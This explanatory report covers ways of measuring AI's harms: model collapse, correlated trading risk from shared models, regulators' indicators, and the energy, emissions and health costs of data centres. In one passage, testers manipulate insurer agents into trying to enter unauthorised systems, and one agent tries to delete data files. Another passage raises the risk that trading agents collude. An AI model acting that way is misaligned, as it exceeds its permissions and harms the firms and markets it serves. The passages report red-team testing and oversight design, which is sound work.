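AI text on the web also becomes training material for new models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, the models lose rare content first and eventually produce nonsense. They called this model collapse. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions an obscure fact, and each new model learns only from 10,000 documents that the previous model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact, and after that no later model can recover it.

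In that example, AI text replaces all earlier text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when it is added to the earlier text instead. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data at every generation makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth generation has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation. In their experiments, language models also did not collapse when the training data still included real data.

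The web is closer to the second case, since old pages mostly stay online and developers can choose what to train on. But Dohmatob and colleagues showed in theory that mixing in even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In practice, models have kept improving rapidly while AI text has spread to about a quarter of web pages. That makes a general collapse unlikely under current practices, but better scores on popular tests could hide the loss of rarely mentioned facts.

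### Outcomes worth measuring

One way to look for informational harm is to track how accurate people's beliefs are. The US General Social Survey has asked a few science questions for many years, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. The answers give a long baseline, but AI is more likely to affect beliefs about recent events, medicines or local politics, which surveys test only occasionally. The persuasion trials measured people's opinions, which can change without becoming more or less accurate.

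There is better data on the range of sources people rely on. Every year, the Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys people in dozens of countries about where they get their news. However, someone who reads five outlets has only one source if all five reprint the same AI summary. People also rely on public question-and-answer sites like Stack Overflow, where activity is easy to count.

The third outcome is society's ability to correct errors. Databases record when journals retract papers, and *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found higher retraction rates for research based on AI. A higher rate is ambiguous because a retraction means both that a paper had a serious problem and that somebody caught it. Scientists also correct errors by publishing studies that find no effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the share of papers with only statistically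 significant results rose sharply in medicine and social science after ChatGPT's release, but without a comparison group, the rise could have other causes.

A more direct measure would be the time between an error's publication and its correction. Researchers could take a fixed set of claims that journals have retracted and check every month how many web pages and AI assistants still repeat them. No one seems to collect such data regularly, whereas anyone can estimate the amount of AI text from each new snapshot of the web.

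## Financial indicators of shared dependence and correlated behaviour

Investigators can use public text to estimate how much people use AI, but it gives them few measures of harm. In financial markets, a harm such as a crash is easy to see because exchanges record every price, but nobody has a full list of which firms use which models.

That list matters because separate firms can make sensible decisions and still endanger the whole system, like the 1,000 funds that all ran on one model. Shared data and suppliers create the same danger, because firms that buy the same data feed share its errors, and banks that depend on the same supplier all lose the service when it fails.

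### Ten firms and one signal

Suppose ten firms hold the same bond. Its price dips if up to three of them sell on the same day and collapses if four or more do. Each firm sells when its model gives a sell signal, which happens on one day in 20. If the signals are independent, the chance of a collapse on any day is 1 minus the sum of the chances of zero, one, two and three sellers.

Chance of four or more sellers = 1 − (0.599 + 0.315 + 0.075 + 0.010) ≈ 0.001

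With 250 trading days a year, that is one collapse about every four years. If all ten firms use the same model and data, they all sell on the same days, one in every 20, and the bond collapses about 12 times a year. An inspector who visited the firms one at a time would find the same records in both cases.

The shared model may even be better than the ones it replaced. Suppose it avoids some false alarms and gives a sell signal on only one day in 50. Each firm then has a good reason to adopt it, but the bond collapses five times a year instead of once every four years.

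Collapses still happen about four times a year if only three of the ten firms share a model and the other seven have independent signals. Whenever the three sell, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven sells on the same day, which is enough to cause a collapse.

This wouldn't last in a real market, because other investors would buy the cheap bonds and the firms would change a model that kept losing them money. Shared signals that occur very rarely are more likely to persist, since nobody has yet had a reason to fix them.

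### Three measures of systemic risk

Banks commonly summarise their own risk as value at risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed only with some small probability. A bank with a weekly 5% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million in one week out of 20. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended the idea to the whole financial system with conditional value at risk (CoVaR), which is the system's VaR in a week when one particular bank is doing badly.

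Probability (system's loss > CoVaR, given that the bank's loss equals its VaR) = 5%

The usual statistic, ΔCoVaR, measures how much higher the system's loss threshold is in a bad week for the bank than in a median one. Suppose the system's weekly losses have a standard deviation of 2%, the bank's losses have a correlation of 0.5 with them, and both are normally distributed. In a median week for the bank, there is a 5% chance that the system loses more than 2.85% of its value. In a week when the bank's loss is at its own 5% threshold, the system's threshold rises to 4.49%, so ΔCoVaR is about 1.6 percentage points.

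ΔCoVaR = 4.49% − 2.85% = 1.64 percentage points

If the correlation were 0.8 instead, ΔCoVaR would be 2.63 points. But a high ΔCoVaR doesn't mean that the bank causes the system's losses, since something else may hurt both at once.

SRISK, developed by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle among others, estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe market fall, such as 40% over six months. It depends on the firm's debt, the market value of its equity, the fraction of its assets it should hold as capital (k), and the fraction of its equity value it would probably lose in the fall (long-run marginal expected shortfall, or LRMES).

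SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

A bank with $920 billion of debt and $80 billion of equity has exactly the 8% of assets that it needs. If its shares would lose half their value in a crash, its capital shortfall, or SRISK, is 0.08 × 920 − 0.92 × 80 × 0.5, or $36.8 billion. Analysts add up the shortfalls of all firms because a bank finds it hard to raise capital when every other bank is trying to do the same. A fund with no debt has no shortfall, so SRISK would not detect it even if it sold at the same time as a hundred others.

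The third measure is the overlap between portfolios. If one fund has 60% of its money in government bonds and 40% in technology shares, and another has 30% and 70%, they have 30% + 40% = 70% of their holdings in common. If the first fund has to sell its shares quickly and pushes their price down by 10%, the second fund loses 7% of its value, even if the two have never done business with each other. Overlap describes holdings on a single date, so it doesn't show that two funds with nothing in common today may buy the same shares next week if they use the same model.

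### Early warnings of a tipping point

Other statistics are meant to warn of a crash. Some ecosystems and climate models recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are close to a tipping point. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own recent past, rises. In the simplest model, a fixed fraction φ of any disturbance remains a day later.

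Today's deviation = φ × yesterday's deviation + a new random shock

If φ is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance is left after five days, but if φ is 0.9, 59% is left. Deviations also accumulate, so the variance of the series is about four times as large when φ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. An analyst would estimate φ over a moving window of perhaps a year and watch for a steady rise.

This has not worked well for stock markets. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three US and two European stock indices and found no critical slowing down before major crashes of the past century. The variance of prices did rise beforehand, though the researchers warn that it can also give false alarms. Their explanation is that growing random shocks can push a market into a crash while it is still far from any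 tipping point. Traders may also weaken the signal, because they can profit from predictable price patterns and their trades tend to remove those patterns.

Even a fairly accurate indicator would give mostly false alarms because crashes are rare. Suppose one crash happens in ten years, and the indicator has an 80% chance of raising an alarm in the month before it and a 5% chance in any other month. Over the ten years it will raise about six false alarms, and about one alarm in eight will be real.

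### Why fragility doesn't implicate AI

None of these statistics contains any information about AI. A high ΔCoVaR could come from a shared AI model, but correlations between firms also increase when interest rates change, when many investors buy the same index funds, or when lenders all demand their money back. Crowded trading can have the same effect, and it predates language models. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used quantitative methods to pick shares lost heavily within days. Khandani and Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more large funds had sold quickly, which hurt others with similar holdings.

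A low CoVaR or SRISK reading doesn't prove safety either. Both measures estimate relationships from past prices, and a rare signal may not have occurred yet. If a shared model produces a sell signal for all its users once in ten years on average, there is a 61% chance that five years of data contain no such signal.

To isolate AI's effect, investigators would have to know which firms adopted which model and when. They could then apply difference-in-differences to pairs of firms. Suppose the correlation between two firms' daily sales rises from 0.10 to 0.25 among pairs that adopt the same model, and from 0.10 to 0.20 among pairs that don't. The estimated effect of sharing a model is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 has some other cause. For US shares, investigators could get the trades from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a regulatory database of orders, but finding out which models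 firms use, and since when, would be harder.

### What financial authorities measure

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) shows how little of this information authorities have. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collect data on how financial firms use AI. Fewer than half do so every year, and none does so more often.

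Only a few financial authorities track market correlations linked to AI. Some of those ask firms to rank herding against other risks of AI, which records the firms' opinions but doesn't measure their behaviour. Firms also differ in how they report models they have bought and modified. Some report them as third-party models and others as their own, so two firms with the same underlying model may appear to have nothing in common.

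The FSB separates direct indicators, which measure the thing of interest, from proxies, which are only related to it.

| Question | Direct indicators | Proxies |
|---|---|---|
| How widely do financial firms use AI? | Inventories of uses; share of firms using AI for each purpose; interviews and company reports | AI patents; AI-related jobs; spending on technology and research |
| Does AI make markets move together? | None available yet | Number of firms using each model or data source; statistical links between AI adoption and prices; how independently AI systems act |

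The proxies for AI adoption are easy to collect but only distantly related to the risk. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years, but this is weak evidence of whether their trading depends on AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services, but it unevenly covers the largest financial firms, whose asset sales could move a market.

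The direct indicators of correlation would be measurements of how AI models interact, or the results of stress tests. Neither exists, so the Financial Stability Board recommends three proxies. The first covers how many firms use each common model, what features those models share, and where their training data comes from. This is close to what the ten-firm example requires, but it can overstate correlation, because two firms may give the same model different instructions and so trade differently. It can also understate correlation, because models from different companies may give similar answers, as the studies of open-ended questions found.

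The second proxy is a statistical association between AI adoption and volatility or correlation in a particular market. The FSB cites Cheng, Lin and Zhao's work on ChatGPT outages as an early example. It warns that causes are hard to establish and that a statistical model may fail when market conditions change. The third proxy is the autonomy of AI systems in trading, lending and investment, which matters because it removes a person who might have hesitated. The FSB also says there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect markets.

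Authorities know more about suppliers. The FSB suggests counting the critical AI services that depend on a single provider, and the systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI. It also wants authorities to judge how easily a firm could switch providers, for example by comparing the price and performance of rival models. In UK surveys that the FSB cites, third parties implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three model providers that firms named most often received 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. These counts don't show how many decisions use each provider's models, and firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material.

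The remaining indicators cover separate risks. They include AI-related cyber incidents, inspectors' findings about how firms manage their models, and customer complaints about AI-driven fraud. A supervisor could use them to find a badly run bank, but not to detect that ten well-run banks are about to sell the same bond.

### Agents in trading, and the new guidance

The risk from AI agents in trading appears to be mostly in the future. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

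Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agrees in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warns that the risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and calls for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank and its fellow regulator survey firms about AI every two years, so the survey could easily miss a rapid increase.

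Tobias Adrian, now at the International Monetary Fund, is concerned that AI could bring faster trading to private and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly. Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, but these markets may lack such safeguards (Adrian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). He adds that agents which interact only with one another may collude, the danger already raised by pricing software, and that regulators may struggle to notice because strategies change quickly.

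The FSB's June draft also warned that the risks of agents can "materialise at great speed" and that staff might not notice or be able to intervene in time, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

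DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists 12 voluntary practices and describes a case from a large life insurer, where testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Approval triggers suit this kind of failure because a person can recognise the action as wrong.

They are less suited to correlated selling. In the ten-firm example, a manager at each firm could find the proposed sale reasonable and approve it. The delay might still help, since managers who took different amounts of time would spread the sales out, and the slower ones would see the price falling before they decided. Two of the 12 practices, keeping records of AI use and considering how concentrated a firm's suppliers are, could produce useful data. But each firm does this for itself, so somebody would have to combine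 the records.

In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) asks whether authorities can observe and contain what firms' models do together across the financial system. One option is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the concern that agents may act too fast for kill switches and other kinds of human oversight. A switch that stopped only the agents running on a faulty model would be less disruptive than one that closed the market, but it would require an up-to-date register of who uses which model.

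### Herding among language-model traders

Researchers have turned to simulated markets because real crashes are rare and data on firms' models are scarce. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are running joint experiments to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

The first results from other researchers are fairly reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments using language models in place of people. Each trader receives private information about an asset and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the private information and following the others. The models herded less than people do, although they could be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and following others was the profitable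 choice.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a different experiment, in which participants trade a risky asset whose fundamental value is known. This experiment is known for producing bubbles and crashes among human traders. In some markets every trader was a copy of one language model, and in others several models competed. The models generally kept the price near the fundamental value and produced much smaller bubbles than people do. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

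That last finding is the worrying one for financial stability. Using similar strategies does no damage when the shared strategy is correct, and traders in this experiment could work out roughly what the asset was worth. But nobody knows the true value of a real company. If copies of one model all overestimate it, there may be too few traders with another view to correct the price.

A low rate of herding also does not rule out correlated selling. Herding in these experiments means copying other traders, but the ten firms that share one signal sell together because they read the same data with the same model, without ever looking at each other. Hansen and Lee's traders had more reason to act differently than firms that subscribe to the same news service, because each trader had private information.

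The results also depend on how researchers build the market. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model decides whether an agent wants to trade, and conventional rules set the price of each order. The language model is meant to reproduce people's tendency to avoid losses, but prices also partly reflect the rules the researchers wrote. Henning and colleagues warn against using language models alone to imitate markets driven by people, because the models failed to reproduce large bubbles. A simulation of today's markets, in which people and AI trade with each other, therefore needs another way to represent the people.

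Researchers can use simulated markets to isolate causes. They can run the same market on the same invented news, once with ten copies of one model and once with ten different models, and attribute any difference in the number of crashes to the models. They can also repeat the run thousands of times, whereas real markets have had only a handful of crashes. But they can't use these simulations to predict how often real markets will crash, because that depends on the instructions, data and limits real firms give their agents.

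A stress test with the firms' own agents would come closer. The Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden replied that the Bank agrees they are valuable and is working on scenarios. A regulator could send every large firm the same 100 invented days of news and prices, have each firm run its agents without placing real orders, and collect the trades the agents would have made. If most firms' agents sold the same bond on the same few days, then before any real sale took place, the regulator would have one of the direct indicators that the FSB says are missing.

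## Environmental accounts: from computing to emissions and illness

Unlike a market crash, illness from computing is almost invisible. Power stations burn fuel to supply AI systems, the wind spreads the pollution over several states, and a few people in a very large population die earlier than they otherwise would, though hospitals cannot tell which ones. But researchers have studied each of these steps for decades, so investigators can estimate the harm by multiplying the estimates for each step.

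| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Electricity per task | Energy used by active and idle computers × overhead / number of tasks |
| Emissions | Electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour at the plants that supply it |
| Change in pollution at each place | Emissions × the change there per tonne emitted |
| Extra deaths at each place | Deaths expected anyway × (1 − exp(−β × change in pollution)) |

Overhead is mostly electricity for cooling and power conversion, and β measures how dangerous the pollutant is.

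### Electricity for one task

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, less energy than a television uses in nine seconds. They metered the machines that serve Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

Energy per prompt = 0.14 (AI chips) + 0.06 (processors and memory) + 0.02 (idle machines) + 0.02 (overhead) = 0.24 Wh

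The estimate would have been 0.10 Wh if it had included only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres. The fuller figure still leaves out training, outside networks and the user's device.

It is also a median, which describes a typical prompt but can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total electricity use. If 99 prompts in 100 use 0.24 Wh and one uses 150 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is 1.74 Wh, so a total based on the median would leave out 86% of the electricity.

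Long agent tasks can differ from chat by that much. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that they used 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The range is wide mainly because 96% of the text the model processed was text it had already processed, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy reprocessing takes. Hausfather assumed that it takes 10% of the energy needed to process new text, and tried 1% and 25% as limits.

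*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compares 134 published estimates of AI energy use. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, but the reference value for an agent task is based only on Hausfather's logs. Only one of the estimates fully counts idle machines, and none of the per-task estimates includes hardware manufacturing.

Researchers have measured the energy used by agents running on smaller models. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a median of 79 Wh per attempt at one set of engineering tasks, on a device that drew about 30 watts but ran for hours. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small model on a consumer device used about 3 Wh on a failed coding task. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that readings from the AI chips alone missed about 44% of the energy a coding agent's computer used. Because energy use varies so much between tasks,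 a count of agent tasks is a poor guide to electricity use without data on how long the tasks ran and on what hardware.

### Average and marginal emissions

Hausfather's logs can be extended to a year, using the average emissions of US electricity.

Prompts per year = 1,138 × 52/8 ≈ 7,400

Electricity = 7,400 × 0.15 kWh ≈ 1,100 kWh

Emissions = 1,100 kWh × 0.341 kg ≈ 375 kg of carbon dioxide

The range of 150 to 730 kg covers only the uncertainty about energy. Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are, and emissions would be about 90% lower if they ran on largely clean power.

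Companies can also choose between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Google's location-based figure for 2024, which reflects the grids its data centres draw on, was 345 grams per kWh. Its market-based figure, which gives credit for clean power the company has bought, was 94 grams. The electricity for one Gemini prompt therefore emits 0.083 grams by the first method or 0.023 grams by the second. Only the location-based method is very useful for studying illness, because paying for a wind farm in one state doesn't clean the air beside a coal plant in another.

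Average emissions are a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions from one more unit of demand. Suppose a region gets 60% of its electricity from wind and nuclear plants and 40% from gas plants that emit 400 kg per megawatt-hour (MWh). The average is 160 kg per MWh. But if the wind and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, any extra electricity comes from gas, and the marginal rate is 400 kg per MWh.

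The average emissions rate is the right one for dividing an existing total among customers, because their shares add up to that total. If every customer in this region used the marginal rate instead, their reported emissions would add up to two and a half times what the region emits. The marginal rate is useful for estimating how emissions would change if an AI company used less power this afternoon. Because this rate varies by the hour, *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), on reducing agents' emissions, uses real-time grid data.

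Neither rate is suited to estimating the emissions of a data centre that will run for 20 years, because steady new demand leads utilities to build new plants, which might be wind or gas, or to keep old coal plants open.

### Adding up tasks, or starting from the top

Investigators can estimate AI's total electricity by multiplying tasks by energy per task. Bahi gives a convenient rule for a billion users.

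Average power in gigawatts = Wh per person per day / 24

If each of them asked for 20 short answers and ten agent tasks a day, their requests would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as the projected average for all the world's data centres in 2026. The short answers account for only 0.3 gigawatts, so the total depends almost entirely on how many agent tasks people run, which is the number outsiders know least about.

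The alternative is to estimate electricity use from the hardware. A million AI chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts at full power, including each chip's share of the rest of the server, would use about 9.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if they ran at 70% of that power with 10% overhead.

1,000,000 × 1.4 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.7 × 1.1 ≈ 9.4 TWh

The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026). The 2025 figure is about 1.7% of the world's electricity use that year, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts at 28,600 TWh. The market researcher Gartner, cited by Bahi, gives a fairly close figure of 447 TWh for data centres in 2025. Such totals include training and idle machines, which most per-task figures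 omit. They also include email, video streaming and everything else data centres do, and they can't be used to identify which agent or company used the power.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the hardware through chip sales. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Capacity to run agents has grown faster, by an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Electricity use may have grown less than either, because newer chips do more work per kWh. The new capacity is unlikely to sit idle, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

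### Cleaner tasks, larger total

The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reports that its median prompt used 1/33 as much energy in May 2025 as a year earlier. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If each task takes a tenth of the energy and total use still rises by half, people must be running 15 times as many tasks of the same kind, or running harder tasks.

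Suppose someone sends 20 chat prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, for a total of 4.8 Wh. A year later, every task uses a tenth of the energy, but the person also gives an agent one task a day, which uses 15 Wh instead of the 150 Wh it would have used before. The daily total is now 15.5 Wh, more than three times as high, but a provider that published only its energy per chat prompt would report a 90% reduction.

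Hausfather calls this the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency, since people would also use more AI as it became able to do more.

### Estimating illness from data centres

The best-known estimate of the resulting illness is in *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. It uses COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If data centres use 5% of a region's electricity, Han and colleagues assign them 5% of the emissions from every power plant in the region, then add an estimate for their diesel backup generators. COBRA calculates how much the pollution changes in each county, how many people fall ill or die as a result, and what that costs.

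Most of the harm comes from fine particles. COBRA uses a low β of 0.00639 and a high β of 0.01133 for deaths. In a county with 10,000 deaths a year, a rise of 0.01 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre would cause between 0.6 and 1.1 extra deaths a year.

| Year and scenario | Electricity | Deaths | Health cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 TWh | 705 | $11.7 billion |
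| 2028, high growth | 580 TWh | 1,262 | $20.9 billion |

The 2023 figures imply about 2.5 deaths per TWh. A million people who used agents as heavily as Hausfather would need 1.1 TWh a year, and the pollution would cause about three deaths a year, or one to seven when the ranges for energy and health are combined. If a million people each sent 20 Gemini prompts a day, the pollution would cause about one death in 230 years. Both estimates assume the 2023 US grid.

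The estimate assumes that data centres take an equal share of power from every plant in a region, which they don't, and using marginal emission rates might give a higher or lower figure. COBRA's emissions data reflect regulations as of May 2018, which Han and colleagues say could introduce substantial uncertainty. They also assume that backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Generators account for only 8% of the 2023 cost, so an error there would have little effect on the national total, though a long blackout could make them a serious local problem. COBRA, like the EPA, treats fine particles as harmful at any concentration, and anyone who doubts that will think the estimated number of deaths is too high. The dollar figure also depends on the value assigned to a life. The total comes to about $15 million per death, including the cost of other illness.

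The headline figure of more than $20 billion is for the high-growth scenario in 2028 and covers all data centres, not only AI. Han and colleagues call the national impact modest, at 1.3% of the health cost of all US fuel burning outside vehicles in 2023. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county was seven times the national average. Several of the most affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

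Carbon accounts would miss this pattern. Across 14 US grid regions, the correlation between marginal carbon emissions and marginal health cost was 0.34. The correlation is weak because the harm from particles depends on who lives downwind, while carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

### Measuring the air near Memphis

Some data centres generate their own power because a grid connection can take years. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, runs on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, which is exempt from the emission limits for power plants. Their hourly emissions aren't reported, and the nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 km away.

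Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines. They subtracted the level over similar land 10 to 20 km away, then compared the result with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025, a method called difference-in-differences. From April to July 2026, the local excess rose by about half the site's earlier nitrogen dioxide level, the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

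The turbines are very probably the cause. The excess grew as more turbines arrived, and it stretched downwind. A placebo comparison of 2025 with 2024, before the turbines were installed, found no significant change. Two power stations in the area would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same rise. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, whose regulators didn't authorise the turbines.

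The number of deaths still comes from modelling. Qiang and colleagues used the turbines' types and running hours to estimate that the turbines emit 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Their main air-quality model converts this to 4.4 deaths a year, a second model gives 6.0, and the main model with a more recent estimate of the danger of fine particles gives 8.5. The satellites can't confirm any of these figures because they detect nitrogen dioxide, whereas the modelled deaths come from particles that form as nitrogen oxides travel for hours through the air, and half of those deaths occur more than about 150 km from the turbines.

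Death records also can't show whether the 4.4 deaths occurred. Even if all of them occurred in one city of a million people, where perhaps 10,000 die each year, chance variation of about 100 deaths would hide them.

Deaths per unit of electricity can be used to check the two modelling studies against each other. The turbines generate roughly 5 TWh a year, so the 4.4 deaths estimated by Qiang and colleagues come to about 0.9 per TWh, compared with 2.5 for Han and colleagues. The estimates differ partly because Qiang and colleagues count only deaths from nitrogen oxides, while much of the grid's damage comes from coal plants' sulphur dioxide and soot. When they include those pollutants, they find that the turbines do about as much damage per unit of electricity as the grid.

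Nearly all the damage comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Over a one-year stay at a single site, fitting a new turbine with the treatment avoids damage worth only 18% of the treatment's cost, but over 30 years of use at successive sites, the benefit is about one and a half times the cost. A regulator who assesses each temporary stay separately would therefore reject the treatment every time. Similarly, a deployer who checks AI actions one at a time would approve each one.

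### Water

Google estimates that cooling its data centres evaporates 0.26 millilitres of water for the median prompt. It calculates this by multiplying the electricity its computers use, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh. The formula doesn't include water that power stations use. Elsworth and colleagues cite a life-cycle assessment by the French company Mistral AI that gives 45 millilitres for one response, so estimates for water vary even more than those for energy. A global total in litres is also a poor measure of harm, because taking the same amount of water may leave a data centre's neighbours short in a dry river basin but may affect nobody in a wet region.

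### What agents set in motion

An agent's actions may affect emissions more than the electricity it uses. With average US electricity, a 150 Wh task emits about 50 grams of carbon dioxide. Suppose a shopping agent makes buying so easy that one task in 100 leads to a purchase that would not otherwise have happened, and that making and delivering the item emits 5 kg. That purchase then emits about as much as the computing for all 100 tasks. If the agent instead combines orders into fewer deliveries, it may prevent more emissions than its computing causes.

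The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. We can't tell from these projections whether AI will raise or lower energy use overall. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) reviewed prominent claims that AI helps the climate and found that most concern older kinds of AI, not the generative systems behind the current growth, and tend to rest on weak evidence. Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, suggests that economists may need new large-scale models because existing ones don't represent changes in technology in enough detail.

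These effects are almost unmeasured because different organisations hold the records of exposure and outcome, as they do for chatbot use and illness. The AI provider may know that an agent placed an order, but the emissions appear in the courier's accounts, and neither company knows whether the customer would have bought the item anyway.

Comparing people who have shopping agents with a holdout group who don't could show whether the agents increase the number of parcels people receive. Suppose people receive five parcels a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and agents raise the number by 1%. A retailer or payment company would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect the increase. It would have to count purchases from every shop, because an order that moves from one shop to another doesn't change the total.

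## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

The gas turbines near Memphis probably cause a few deaths a year, but nobody can name the people who die. It is just as hard to divide responsibility for the damage between the data centre's owner and the people whose requests it processes.

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it harmed a particular person). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, explains that epidemiology addresses general causation. Epidemiology can also estimate how much of the observed harm an exposure caused. But even a reliable estimate of how much depression chatbots cause would not show which provider, deployer or user caused which part of it.

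### How much of the harm AI caused

The population attributable fraction (PAF) is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* defines it by comparing the actual number of cases with the number expected if nobody had been exposed.

PAF = (actual cases − cases expected without the exposure) / actual cases

Suppose that each year an illness affects 1.2% of people who use AI and 1% of people who don't. The relative risk (RR), the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, is then 1.2. In a population with a million of each, users have 12,000 cases a year and non-users have 10,000. If AI causes the whole difference, there would have been 20,000 cases without it.

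PAF = (22,000 − 20,000) / 22,000 ≈ 9%

Among users alone, the share is larger.

Share of users' cases due to AI = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

If nothing distinguishes one user's case from another's, 17% is also the probability of causation, the chance that AI caused any particular user's illness. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which under this formula requires a relative risk above 2. All 12,000 users who fell ill would therefore lose in court, and the provider would pay nothing for the 2,000 illnesses that AI caused. If the relative risk were 2.5, the probability would be 60%, so every user who fell ill could win, and the provider would pay for all the cases although it had caused only 60% of them.

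Courts could instead make the provider pay 17% of each user's loss. The total would be right, but most of the money would go to people who would have fallen ill anyway.

### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that the exposure causes the whole difference in rates. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* warns that a definition based on association alone could attribute heart disease to doctor visits. Even when the relative risk is adjusted for confounding, a standard formula for the PAF can still be biased, as Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*.

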